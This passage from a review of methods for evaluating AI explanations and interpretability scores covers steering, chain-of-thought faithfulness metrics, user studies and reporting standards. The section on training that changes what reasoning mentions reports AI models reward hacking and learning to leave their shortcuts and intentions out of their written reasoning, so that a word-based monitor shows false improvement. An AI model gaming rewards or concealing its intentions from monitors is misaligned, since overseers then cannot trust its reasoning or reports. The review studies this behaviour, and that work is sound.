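Heap and colleagues also offer a more favorable interpretation of the scores. Language has a sparse structure, since any given word or topic appears only occasionally, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. In the random versions, a given token still starts as the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever the token is "river", and the label "the word river" is correct. In the noise control, the same token starts as a different vector each time, so no label could predict the activity.

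On this reading, the metric gives the right result for a narrow question. Each autoencoder was trained on the version of the model that it described, and a correct description of a random model should score well. But that score isn't evidence that the model has learned concepts. Heap and colleagues used small artificial examples to show that random networks can preserve sparse structure, and possibly add to it, but they leave open whether preserving it or adding to it explains their results.

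They did find a measure that distinguished the trained models from the random versions. For each internal feature, they took the passages that activated it most and used entropy to measure how its total activity was spread across different tokens. The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active only on "river", and ln 4, or 1.39, for one that is equally active on "river", "lake", "stream" and "canal". In the trained models, entropy increased from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way.

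Entropy is useful in combination with the fuzzing score. If a feature is active on many different tokens and a short label still predicts its activity, the feature is probably more than a detector for a single word. Entropy alone is not a quality score, because the noise control had consistently high entropy, and a feature active on many unrelated tokens would too.

### Interpretability scores and steering

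People often want labelled internal features so that they can change what a model does. In steering, they add a feature's direction v to the activations while the model is writing:

x<sub>steer</sub> = x + αmv

where m is a typical scale for that feature, such as its maximum activity, and α sets the strength. With a feature labelled "cake", the model should bring up cake more often.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with better interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders across three language models, five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity. A judge gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give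 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives a score of zero.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. So if we ignore ties, the autoencoder with the better interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

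The strength of the relationship varied with the autoencoders' sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest and slightly negative at the two least sparse levels, though not clearly different from zero. When the researchers selected the internal features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, and its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Some of that fall may be due to the selection itself, because correlations tend to shrink when we keep only cases that do well on one of the two measures.

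A weak correlation is not surprising, since the two scores measure different things. A label describes the text that activates a feature, while steering depends on the text the model produces when someone strengthens that feature. A feature that is active after the word "Eiffel" might be accurately labeled "references to the Eiffel Tower" but mainly make "Tower" more likely as the next word. Someone who chooses features for steering should test them by steering, and use the interpretability score only to narrow the candidates.

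### Training a model towards a faithfulness score

The evaluations so far treat the language model as fixed. Developers can also train a model to get better scores, which changes how to interpret an improvement. An attribution can only score better by describing the same model better, whereas a better score for written reasoning may reflect a change in the model itself. The model's answers may have come to depend more on its reasoning, which would be a real gain in faithfulness, or its text may just have become better suited to the metric.

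Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, ran the FaithMATE test mentioned earlier, which checks whether improving one metric also improves others. They generated several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model on the best ones. In some runs, they also used the worst ones as examples to avoid. Then they measured the change in the other metrics. They left out the hint test because Young had shown how much its results depend on the classifier.

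| Metric | Change or comparison | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut the reasoning short | The answer becomes less likely |
| Adding Mistake | Insert an error and let the model continue | The answer becomes less likely |
| Filler Token | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The answer becomes less likely |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays as likely |
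| CC-SHAP | Compare the input's attributions for the answer and for the reasoning | They are similar |
| Unlearning | Make the model forget a reasoning step | The answer changes |

Across three models, training towards one of the first four metrics improved another of those four in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. If the direction of change were random, we would expect about 36 improvements on each set. Training towards the unlearning metric improved the other metrics more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases.

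The gains can be uneven, as in the results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. For Paraphrasing, a score closer to zero is better.

| Trained towards | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
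| Filler Token | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training towards Adding Mistake almost doubled the Adding Mistake score but hardly affected Early Answering and made Paraphrasing worse. A developer who reported only the Adding Mistake score would give a very misleading picture. Oddly, training towards Filler Token improved Early Answering more than training towards Early Answering did.

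Across all the models, Paraphrasing got worse in 8 of the 12 cases where the target was Adding Mistake. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two may conflict, because Adding Mistake rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning and Paraphrasing rewards it for staying the same. This is plausible, but 8 out of 12 is weak evidence, because if Paraphrasing were equally likely to improve or get worse, it would get worse in at least 8 cases about 19% of the time.

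Gains that carry over from one metric to another also don't prove greater faithfulness. Early Answering, Adding Mistake and Filler Token all damage the reasoning and measure how far the probability of the answer falls, so they can share a flaw. Sun and colleagues found that most of the shared improvement came from reasoning that agreed better with the final answer. Such agreement is desirable, but reasoning can support an answer perfectly and still omit the hint that led to it. Sun and colleagues state that they did not test whether the metrics are valid.

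### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

A more serious problem arises when training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to leave its intentions out of the text.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a similar case at Google. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

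*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If that increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

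In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison covers two runs, but the direction agrees with OpenAI's earlier result. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The problem was visible in the share of silent shortcuts because that metric compares the text with evidence from the solutions, which don't depend on what the model writes about them.

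Training can also have the opposite effect. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes how researchers at the company Scale trained models to mention the cues in a prompt that influenced them, such as a professor's opinion. After later training rewarded them for using such cues, these models still relied on the cues but almost always mentioned doing so, whereas ordinary models usually did not.

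For a developer who can't prevent every shortcut, reasoning that reveals shortcuts is clearly better than reasoning that doesn't. But the hint test alone can't establish that training a model to reveal shortcuts worked as intended, because it counts only the cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that blamed every hint it saw would score 100%. The evaluator should therefore also measure how often the model blames a hint in its reasoning when its answer stayed the same. If a model blames the hint in 95% of the cases where its answer changed and 5% of those where it didn't, its reasoning is informative about the hint's influence. If the second figure is 90%, the reasoning is almost uninformative.

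## Whether high-scoring explanations help people

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be of no use to the person who reads it. People who cite a high score as a reason for showing explanations to users usually expect that users will find them clear, feel more confident in their decisions, or make better decisions. Any of these can happen without the others. A fraud analyst may find an explanation clear and feel more confident, yet approve the same fraudulent payments as before.

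### Proxy tasks, user studies and experts at work

Researchers have three main ways to find out how an explanation affects people. The cheapest is a proxy task, which is simpler than the real job. In forward simulation, for example, people use explanations to try to predict the model's output. In a user study, people who resemble the intended users rate explanations or make decisions with them, usually on test cases. The most realistic option is to have experts use the explanations in their normal work, but experts are expensive, and in a field such as lending it can take years to find out whether a decision was right.

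Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that success in a proxy task doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. They regard such success as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that doesn't help people predict the model in a simple setting probably won't help them in a complicated one.

### The fraud-review audit

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) audited explanations in a setting fairly close to real use. It compared eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in how they replace a missing feature. The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, including real card payments and credit applications. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in the control condition, an explanation with a bar chart of the four most important features and short sentences based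 on it. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", stated how confident they were, and rated any explanation they saw as clear or confusing.

The audit reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. Suppose participants find half of all explanations clear, so the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 0.57 for one variant would then mean odds of 0.57, so participants would find about 36% of its explanations clear. In the table, the odds ratios for clarity compare each variant with the average explanation, while those for confidence and accuracy compare it with no explanation.

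| Variant | Replacement for a missing feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | The average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | Values from a random real case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
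| Joint-marginal | Each value from a separate random case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | Values that are likely given the known features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

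The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the filtered conditional variant had the best insertion score. Both scores measure faithfulness, but participants rated these two variants the most confusing. They also took about 16% longer on a typical case with the zero baseline than with no explanation. The variant they found clearest, joint-marginal, tied for the lowest insertion score.

This is good evidence against using these scores to predict clarity, although the zero baseline's lead on deletion was small compared with the spread of the scores. The metrics also evaluated the whole attribution, with up to 54 features, while participants saw only the top four, so some of the mismatch may come from the features the bar chart left out.

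No variant clearly improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. For the conditional variant, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.68 to 1.44. If participants were right 80% of the time without explanations, that interval would correspond to being right 73% to 85% of the time with them.

The evidence on confidence is stronger. All eight odds ratios were above 1, and the largest was 1.58. If participants reported strong confidence in 30% of cases without an explanation, that ratio would raise the share to 40%. The conditional and counterfactual variants raised confidence most, but they were also the most likely to name the wrong main reason. The researchers had trained a neural network to estimate the Shapley values quickly enough for real use. For these two variants, its top feature matched that of a slower, more precise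 calculation only 63% and 53% of the time, compared with at least 80% for the others.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Their results fit this concern but don't establish it, because people can feel more confident without following the model more often. A direct test would compare how often participants accepted wrong scores with and without explanations. Participants made far more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). They may often have followed the score regardless of the explanation, or these cases may have been harder.

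The researchers also tested whether metrics predicted people's reactions to individual cases. They found no positive association between the standard metrics and clarity or confidence. They also report that people were less confident when explanations were sparser, meaning concentrated on fewer features. However, their sparsity metric gives sparser explanations a lower number. Unless they reversed it for this analysis, a negative association between the metric and confidence would mean that people were more confident with sparser explanations.

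Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, so the audit's results come mostly from other people doing an analyst's task. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. This gave them access to real transactions and a realistic review system, but outsiders can't inspect the payment data. All the data were tabular, and the researchers caution that results may differ for images and text.

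### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues generated a different kind of explanation, counterfactuals, and asked people only for their opinions. A typical counterfactual might show which features of a mushroom would have to differ for the model to call it edible. The three datasets were about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

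The researchers selected 85 explanations, and 167 participants rated 12 each, so every explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into one quality score and compared it with seven metrics, such as the number of features changed and the size of the change.

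Across all 85 explanations, only one metric, the trust score, correlated clearly with the quality score. The trust score tests whether the altered input lies closer to real examples of its new class than to those of other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

The overall figures obscure stronger correlations in individual datasets, which had opposite signs. Several metrics correlated negatively with some of the ratings for mushrooms (−0.38 to −0.64) and positively for obesity (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. A metric that works on one dataset may therefore be useless or misleading on another.

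The direction of these correlations is unclear because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. They take the mushroom results to mean that people prefer fewer and smaller changes, but if they didn't reverse the scale, the same numbers mean that people preferred more and larger ones. This doesn't affect the conclusion that the relationships were weak overall and inconsistent.

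Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five types of statistical model and measured how well each predicted new ratings using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average rating. Even the best type of model averaged −0.47, which is worse than guessing the average. But with only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, a model with several metrics can easily learn accidental patterns, so these failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

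### An earlier warning from question answering

Researchers noticed similar problems before the current generation of language models. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that answered questions using Wikipedia and selected sentences to support each answer. A public leaderboard ranked the systems by joint-F1, which combines answer accuracy with the overlap between the selected sentences and those human annotators chose.

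The researchers took ten systems from the leaderboard and added five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers rated 25 answers from one system. The scores for answers tracked people's ratings of correctness fairly well, but most correlations between explanation scores and human ratings were below 0.5. No explanation score corresponded to a particular quality such as helpfulness.

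The correlation between joint-F1 and the human ratings also fell over time, from moderately positive among earlier systems to weaker and in some cases negative among later ones. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Training a model towards a metric, as described in the previous section, can have the same effect.

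This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Each period included only a few of the ten real systems, and only five people rated each system. Correlations also tend to shrink when the systems become more alike, which can happen on a leaderboard even if nobody exploits the metric. The study was revised in 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest, especially since its metric measured agreement with annotators rather than faithfulness to a model.

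### Written explanations with AI judges

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether well-written explanations lead to better decisions. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned SHAP attributions for forecasts of a household's electricity use into short texts, using a procedure whose texts had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. The same two models then stood in for readers and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

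The texts didn't improve accuracy in any of the experiments. In one, the judges chose which of four ranges a forecast's error fell in. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the text. In another, the texts made the judges less likely to notice when abnormal input made a forecast unreliable.

Lukassen and colleagues also report that the texts raised the judges' stated confidence, and that uninformative text had a similar effect. The first experiment only weakly supports this. Average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 with the basic information, 3.81 with the SHAP values and error statistics, and 3.92 with the text as well. Most of the increase came before the text was added, and the further increase with the text was not statistically significant.

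These results are weak evidence about human readers. A language model's confidence rating is just part of its output, and added text may affect it in ways that it wouldn't affect a person's confidence. The judges also already had the numbers that the text described. People usually write such texts because many readers can't interpret a list of SHAP values, so a person might benefit from the text even if a language model doesn't. The study is a good reason to run the same experiments with people, but it can't replace those experiments.

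### Why a faithful explanation need not be useful

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a common mistake to conflate an explanation's faithfulness with its usefulness, and recommends testing each separately. A deletion score is supposed to show whether an attribution describes the model. If it does that, it works as intended even when analysts find the attribution confusing.

A faithful explanation can be hard to read because it contains too much or because the model itself behaves strangely. A complete list of a neural network's parameters would be entirely faithful, but nobody could use it. If a fraud model relies on an odd combination of the time of day and the currency, a correct explanation will probably confuse an analyst, and a clearer one that mentions only the payment size would be wrong.

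People may also like an explanation that is unrelated to how the model works. Schuff and colleagues imagine replacing a system with one that gives the same answer for different reasons, but keeping the explanation. Readers would find the explanation just as convincing, but it would no longer be faithful. User ratings therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature needs a faithful explanation, even if users dislike it.

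So the fraud-review audit isn't evidence that the deletion and insertion metrics are bad measures of faithfulness. But the reply doesn't justify presenting a high faithfulness score as evidence that users will benefit. A developer who makes that claim has to test it on users.

### When a score did predict what people could do

The best evidence that faithfulness matters to people comes from an experiment in which Baer and colleagues controlled it directly. They gave 200 participants line graphs that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a small section of the line, hard to find among the random ups and downs, contained a peak or a valley. The explanation was a highlighted area. For some participants it covered the right section exactly, and for others they shifted it partly to one side.

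Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the right section | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Increasing the accuracy of explanations from 70% to 85% overlap clearly helped participants, but increasing it from 55% to 70% made little or no difference. Improving a poor explanation by 15 percentage points might therefore not help users at all. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

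Even with a perfect explanation (100% overlap), only 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the decisions, and many of the others stayed near chance. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. With 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted its decisions barely better than chance.

Baer and colleagues could set the overlap exactly because they had designed the data and used no model. With a real model, an evaluator has to estimate faithfulness, for instance with a deletion test. The experiment shows that faithfulness can affect understanding, but not that existing metrics measure faithfulness well enough to predict the effect.

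A larger study gives a reason for doubt. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 1,150 people could learn to predict the output of image classifiers. Participants first saw images with the classifier's output and an attribution map, then predicted its output for new images without a map. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of training, participants who had seen GradCAM maps predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen no maps. Participants shown maps made without using the classifier scored 61%, so the benefit didn't come simply from having something extra to look at.

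Some methods also helped with a leaf classifier, but none helped with one that often confused two species of fox. Deletion scores didn't predict which methods would help, and some of the least useful methods had very good scores.

Another metric better predicted whether the maps helped. Colin and colleagues used a program that approximates human judgments of similarity to measure how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike they looked, the less the maps helped. This is plausible because a map can show that the classifier relies on a fox's ears but not which feature of the ears matters. However, the study included only three tasks, and much of the correlation may come from the fox task, where the regions were very similar and no method helped. The metric is probably more useful for recognising when attribution maps are unsuitable than for choosing between them.

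Chen, Johnson and colleagues had more success by designing a score for each use (*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, 2022). Their method, SimEvals, trains a small machine-learning model on the information a user would see, including the explanation, and tests whether it can answer the question the user would face. They tried this on three uses: predicting a model's output, predicting how the output would respond to a change in one feature, and detecting errors in the training data. When the small model did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people did too.

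This is encouraging, but a small model may find patterns in an explanation that people overlook, and it doesn't have people's biases. Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also concludes that replacing people isn't yet realistic.

Developers can also train a score on human ratings. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, had football fans rate 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot. They trained a classifier on some of these ratings, together with faithfulness and stability scores, to recognise explanations that people would rate poorly. Its AUROC was only 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, even though the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters strongly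 disagreed. The ratings also measure only whether fans agreed with an explanation, so they don't show whether it would improve anyone's decisions.

### Designing a small user test

In a useful and fairly simple test, participants make the decision that the explanation is meant to support, on cases where the evaluator knows the right answer. Some see the explanation and others see only the model's output. The evaluator can also show a third group an uninformative explanation, such as one computed for a different case, to check whether any effect depends on the explanation's content.

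The cases should include many where the model is wrong, because explanations can help with some cases and do harm with others. Suppose a test gives these invented results:

| Cases | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 85% | 93% |
| Model is wrong | 50% | 30% |

The explanation makes people follow the model more often, whether or not the model is right. If the model is wrong in half of the test cases, the explanation lowers overall accuracy from 67.5% to 61.5%. If the model is wrong in only 10% of real cases, the explanation would raise overall accuracy from 81.5% to 86.7%. Both results are correct, but they depend on how often the model is wrong, so the evaluator should report accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

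In 1,000 real cases, the explanation would prevent 72 mistakes where the model is right and cause 20 where the model is wrong. If each mistake it causes is more than 3.6 times as harmful as each one it prevents, the explanation does more harm than good.

Evaluators should record how confident people are after each decision and compare their confidence when they are right and when they are wrong. An explanation that raises confidence only when people are right is helpful, but one that raises it just as much when they are wrong may discourage them from checking. Clarity ratings are also worth collecting, as long as evaluators don't treat them as a measure of understanding.

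Before the test, the evaluator should decide how large a change in accuracy would matter. Baer and colleagues chose ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 decisions. They tested both whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of that size. The same idea works in both directions if we look at the confidence interval for the change. With a limit of five points, the results might read as follows:

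| 95% interval for the change in accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +2 to +12 points | The explanation helps. |
| −12 to −2 points | The explanation does harm. |
| −3 to +4 points | Any effect is too small to matter. |
| −8 to +9 points | The test was too small to tell. |

It is easy to mistake the last result for the one above it, since neither is statistically significant.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, the evaluator needs about 15.7 × (σ/d)² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of individual accuracy. If σ is 20 points, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 63 people per group, and a five-point difference takes about 250. Looking only at the cases where the model is wrong takes more people, because fewer decisions give a less precise estimate of each person's accuracy. Recruiting members of the public needn't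 be expensive. Baer and colleagues paid 200 people £3 each, or £600 in total.

Experts are harder to find, so it often makes sense to have each one work both with and without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase test to see whether people predict a language model's behavior better after seeing its explanations. But Colin and colleagues warn that if people always see the same cases first without explanations and then with them, they may improve just through practice. Using different cases in each condition and varying the order reduces this problem.

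The number of experts still limits the test's precision, however many cases each one reviews. Suppose ten analysts take part and their changes in accuracy have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval extends almost 11 points on either side of the average change. Such a test could reveal a serious problem before the explanations reach more users, but it couldn't rule out a five-point fall in accuracy.

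## Reporting a score and checking one reported by others

Most people who see an explanation-quality score find it in a paper, a brochure or an audit file and cannot rerun the evaluation. They can interpret the score only if the evaluator recorded enough about it. In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed a standard form for recording this information, the XAI (explainable AI) Evaluation Card. They modelled it on model cards, which describe what an AI model does and for whom.

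### The XAI Evaluation Card

The card is meant for studies that introduce a new metric. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found five recurring problems with how researchers report evaluations. The card's four parts address these problems.

| Part | What the researchers fill in | Problems it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The metric's name, the properties it should measure, and whether the evidence comes from computation alone, user studies or experts at work | Researchers introduce metrics without naming the property they target. |
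| Scope and context | The type of model and data, whether the explanations cover single outputs or the whole model, and all assumptions | Researchers report results without the conditions under which they hold. |
| Implementation and validation | A link to the code, evidence of sensitivity and stability, ways to cheat, and known failures | Few metrics come with a sensitivity or stability analysis. Many have no available code. |
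| Relationships and limitations | Similar metrics, what to do if they conflict, and when not to use this one | Researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret conflicts between metrics. |

The question about ways to cheat is especially useful, because papers that propose a metric rarely discuss how a method could score well without explaining anything better. The question about the source of the evidence is meant to keep people from drawing conclusions about users from a purely technical metric.

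Gipiškis and Kurasova deliberately made the card non-prescriptive. Researchers may use any metric and any kind of validation, and can mark a field as not applicable with a brief justification. This lets the same form cover heatmaps of photographs and attributions for tables of data. But a complete card doesn't show that a metric is good, since someone could fill in every field while truthfully reporting that nobody has validated the metric. Gipiškis and Kurasova call the card a minimal standard and don't try to settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

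They hope conferences will add the card to their existing reproducibility checklists, starting with small workshops. Researchers could save time by having a language model draft factual fields, such as the link to the code, and writing the fields that require judgement themselves.

### Testing the card on its own example

Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in a card for deletion AUC, the area under the deletion curve, and much of it is helpful. They warn that the score is very sensitive to the replacement value and advise against using it alone. They also recommend prioritizing it over the insertion score when the user needs to know which features are necessary for the model's output, as in some safety audits.

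However, the example treats a higher score as better, although a lower area under the curve is better. Its warnings about cheating and correlated features would be correct for the area over the curve. Someone who used the card to compare two methods with scores of 0.12 and 0.35 would choose the worse one.

This is probably a slip, but it is easy to miss because the template has no field for direction. The template also has no field for settings. The example covers image classification, image segmentation and text, and any model that outputs probabilities or logits (raw scores not yet converted to probabilities). An area computed from probabilities lies between 0 and 1, while one computed from logits could be almost any number. Two studies could therefore attach the same card to scores that are not comparable.

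A card describes a metric in general, so it can't record the settings of every later evaluation. It would be better to add two fields to the card and to publish the other details with each score. For deletion AUC, the additions could look like this:

| Field to add | Where it belongs | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and range | Card | Lower is better; from 0 to 1 if the outputs are probabilities and the area is an average |
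| Calculation | Card | The formula, including whether the original output counts |
| Settings | Each score | Replacement value, signed or unsigned ranking, group size, stopping point |
| Software | Each score | Library and version, and any changes to the code |
| Sample | Each score | Number of inputs, how the evaluator chose them, and a confidence interval |
| Control | Each score | The score of random attributions on the same inputs |
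| Variation | Each score | The results with other reasonable settings |
| Claim | Each score | What the evaluator thinks the score shows, in one sentence |

### A checklist for attributions and a framework for medical AI

Other researchers have proposed forms for different parts of an evaluation. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and two colleagues, all at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a framework and scorecard for explanations in medical devices. Despite their affiliation, they present the framework as a basis for discussion, not as a rule.

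| Proposal | What it documents | Whom it is for | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis and Kurasova | A new metric | Researchers who propose metrics, and their reviewers | Tests of the metric, ways to cheat and known failures |
| Sarpong and Commey | The attributions in a study | Authors and reviewers | A randomisation test, a faithfulness score and a stability score |
| Lago and colleagues | The explanations in a medical device | Mainly clinicians, but also developers and regulators | Scores for consistency, plausibility and fidelity, and a test with medical professionals |

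Sarpong and Commey want authors to state exactly which output they explain, what counts as a feature, what the reference input is and how the method treats missing features. They also want authors to report random seeds, approximation errors and any smoothing or rescaling of the attributions before display. This is much more detail than the card requires, but most of it concerns the explanation method rather than the metric.

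Their two worked examples are still missing information. In one, the attributions for a credit-risk model have an infidelity of 0.012 when the inputs receive random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The example omits the stability score that the checklist calls for. It also leaves out that lower infidelity is better and what a control would score, neither of which the checklist requires.

An infidelity of 0.012 may be worse than it looks. Infidelity is an average squared error, and the square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the attributions typically mispredict the change in the model's probability by about 0.11. An attribution that gives every feature zero importance predicts no change, so it would also score 0.012 if the noise typically changes the probability by 0.11. Reporting the all-zero attribution's score as a control would show whether the explanation is more accurate than predicting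 no change.

Lago and colleagues put more emphasis on the people who will use the explanation. They evaluate four criteria in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: similar inputs should get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation should agree with what experts consider relevant.
3. Fidelity, their term for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness: the explanation should help medical professionals do the task better or faster.

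Evaluators can test the first three on existing data. Only methods that pass would go on to the expensive studies with medical professionals. The scorecard also describes the intended audience and task, the method's limitations and how the evaluators validated it.

The researchers applied the first three criteria to two heatmap methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. Ablation CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity. The researchers did not test usefulness.

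The fixed order saves money, but it can discard explanations that would reveal a classifier's flaws. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a flawed classifier that recognises sick patients from information in the background of the image. A faithful explanation would highlight the background, and so have low plausibility. If evaluators reject it at that stage, they could miss the flaw. A developer looking for such flaws should test fidelity first.

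One of their examples of high fidelity is also doubtful. When they removed the most highlighted region of an image, the heatmap changed a lot but the model's prediction stayed the same. They count the large change in the heatmap as a sign of fidelity, but in a deletion test the unchanged prediction would count against the explanation, because the model evidently didn't need that region.

The framework has no pass mark for any of the four criteria. Lago and colleagues leave developers to set thresholds and justify them for each application.

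### An audit of "our explanations are 0.82 faithful"

Suppose a company sells a model that flags insurance claims for possible fraud, and its brochure promises that "our explanations are 0.82 faithful". The company and all its numbers are invented. Some readers will take the sentence to mean that 82% of each explanation is true, but no common metric measures that. An auditor should first ask **which metric, code and settings** produced the number, because 0.82 could mean very different things:

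| Metric | What 0.82 would mean |
|---|---|
| Area under the deletion curve | The model's output stayed high as the important features disappeared, which is a poor result. |
| One minus that area | The output fell quickly, which is good if it falls more slowly with a random ranking. |
| Faithfulness correlation | Larger attributions mostly went with larger falls in the output. |
| Pointing-Game | The highest attribution was inside the expected region on 82% of images, which isn't evidence of faithfulness. |
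| Hint test | 82% of the relevant responses mentioned the hint, according to some classifier. |

The company replies that it used one minus the area. It took 500 claims the model had flagged, zeroed their 30 features one at a time, starting with the most important, and averaged the model's fraud probability over all the steps. The average was 0.18, so the score was 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The company wrote its own code, so the auditor should rerun it or at least recalculate the score for a few claims by hand. The auditor should also ask whether anyone tuned the explanations to do well on this metric, which Seth and Sankarapu list as a form of manipulation.

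The calculation also determines **whether a higher or lower score is better**. The company subtracted the area from 1, so a higher score is better. If it had printed the area itself in the brochure, the same result would have been 0.18, and a lower score would have been better.

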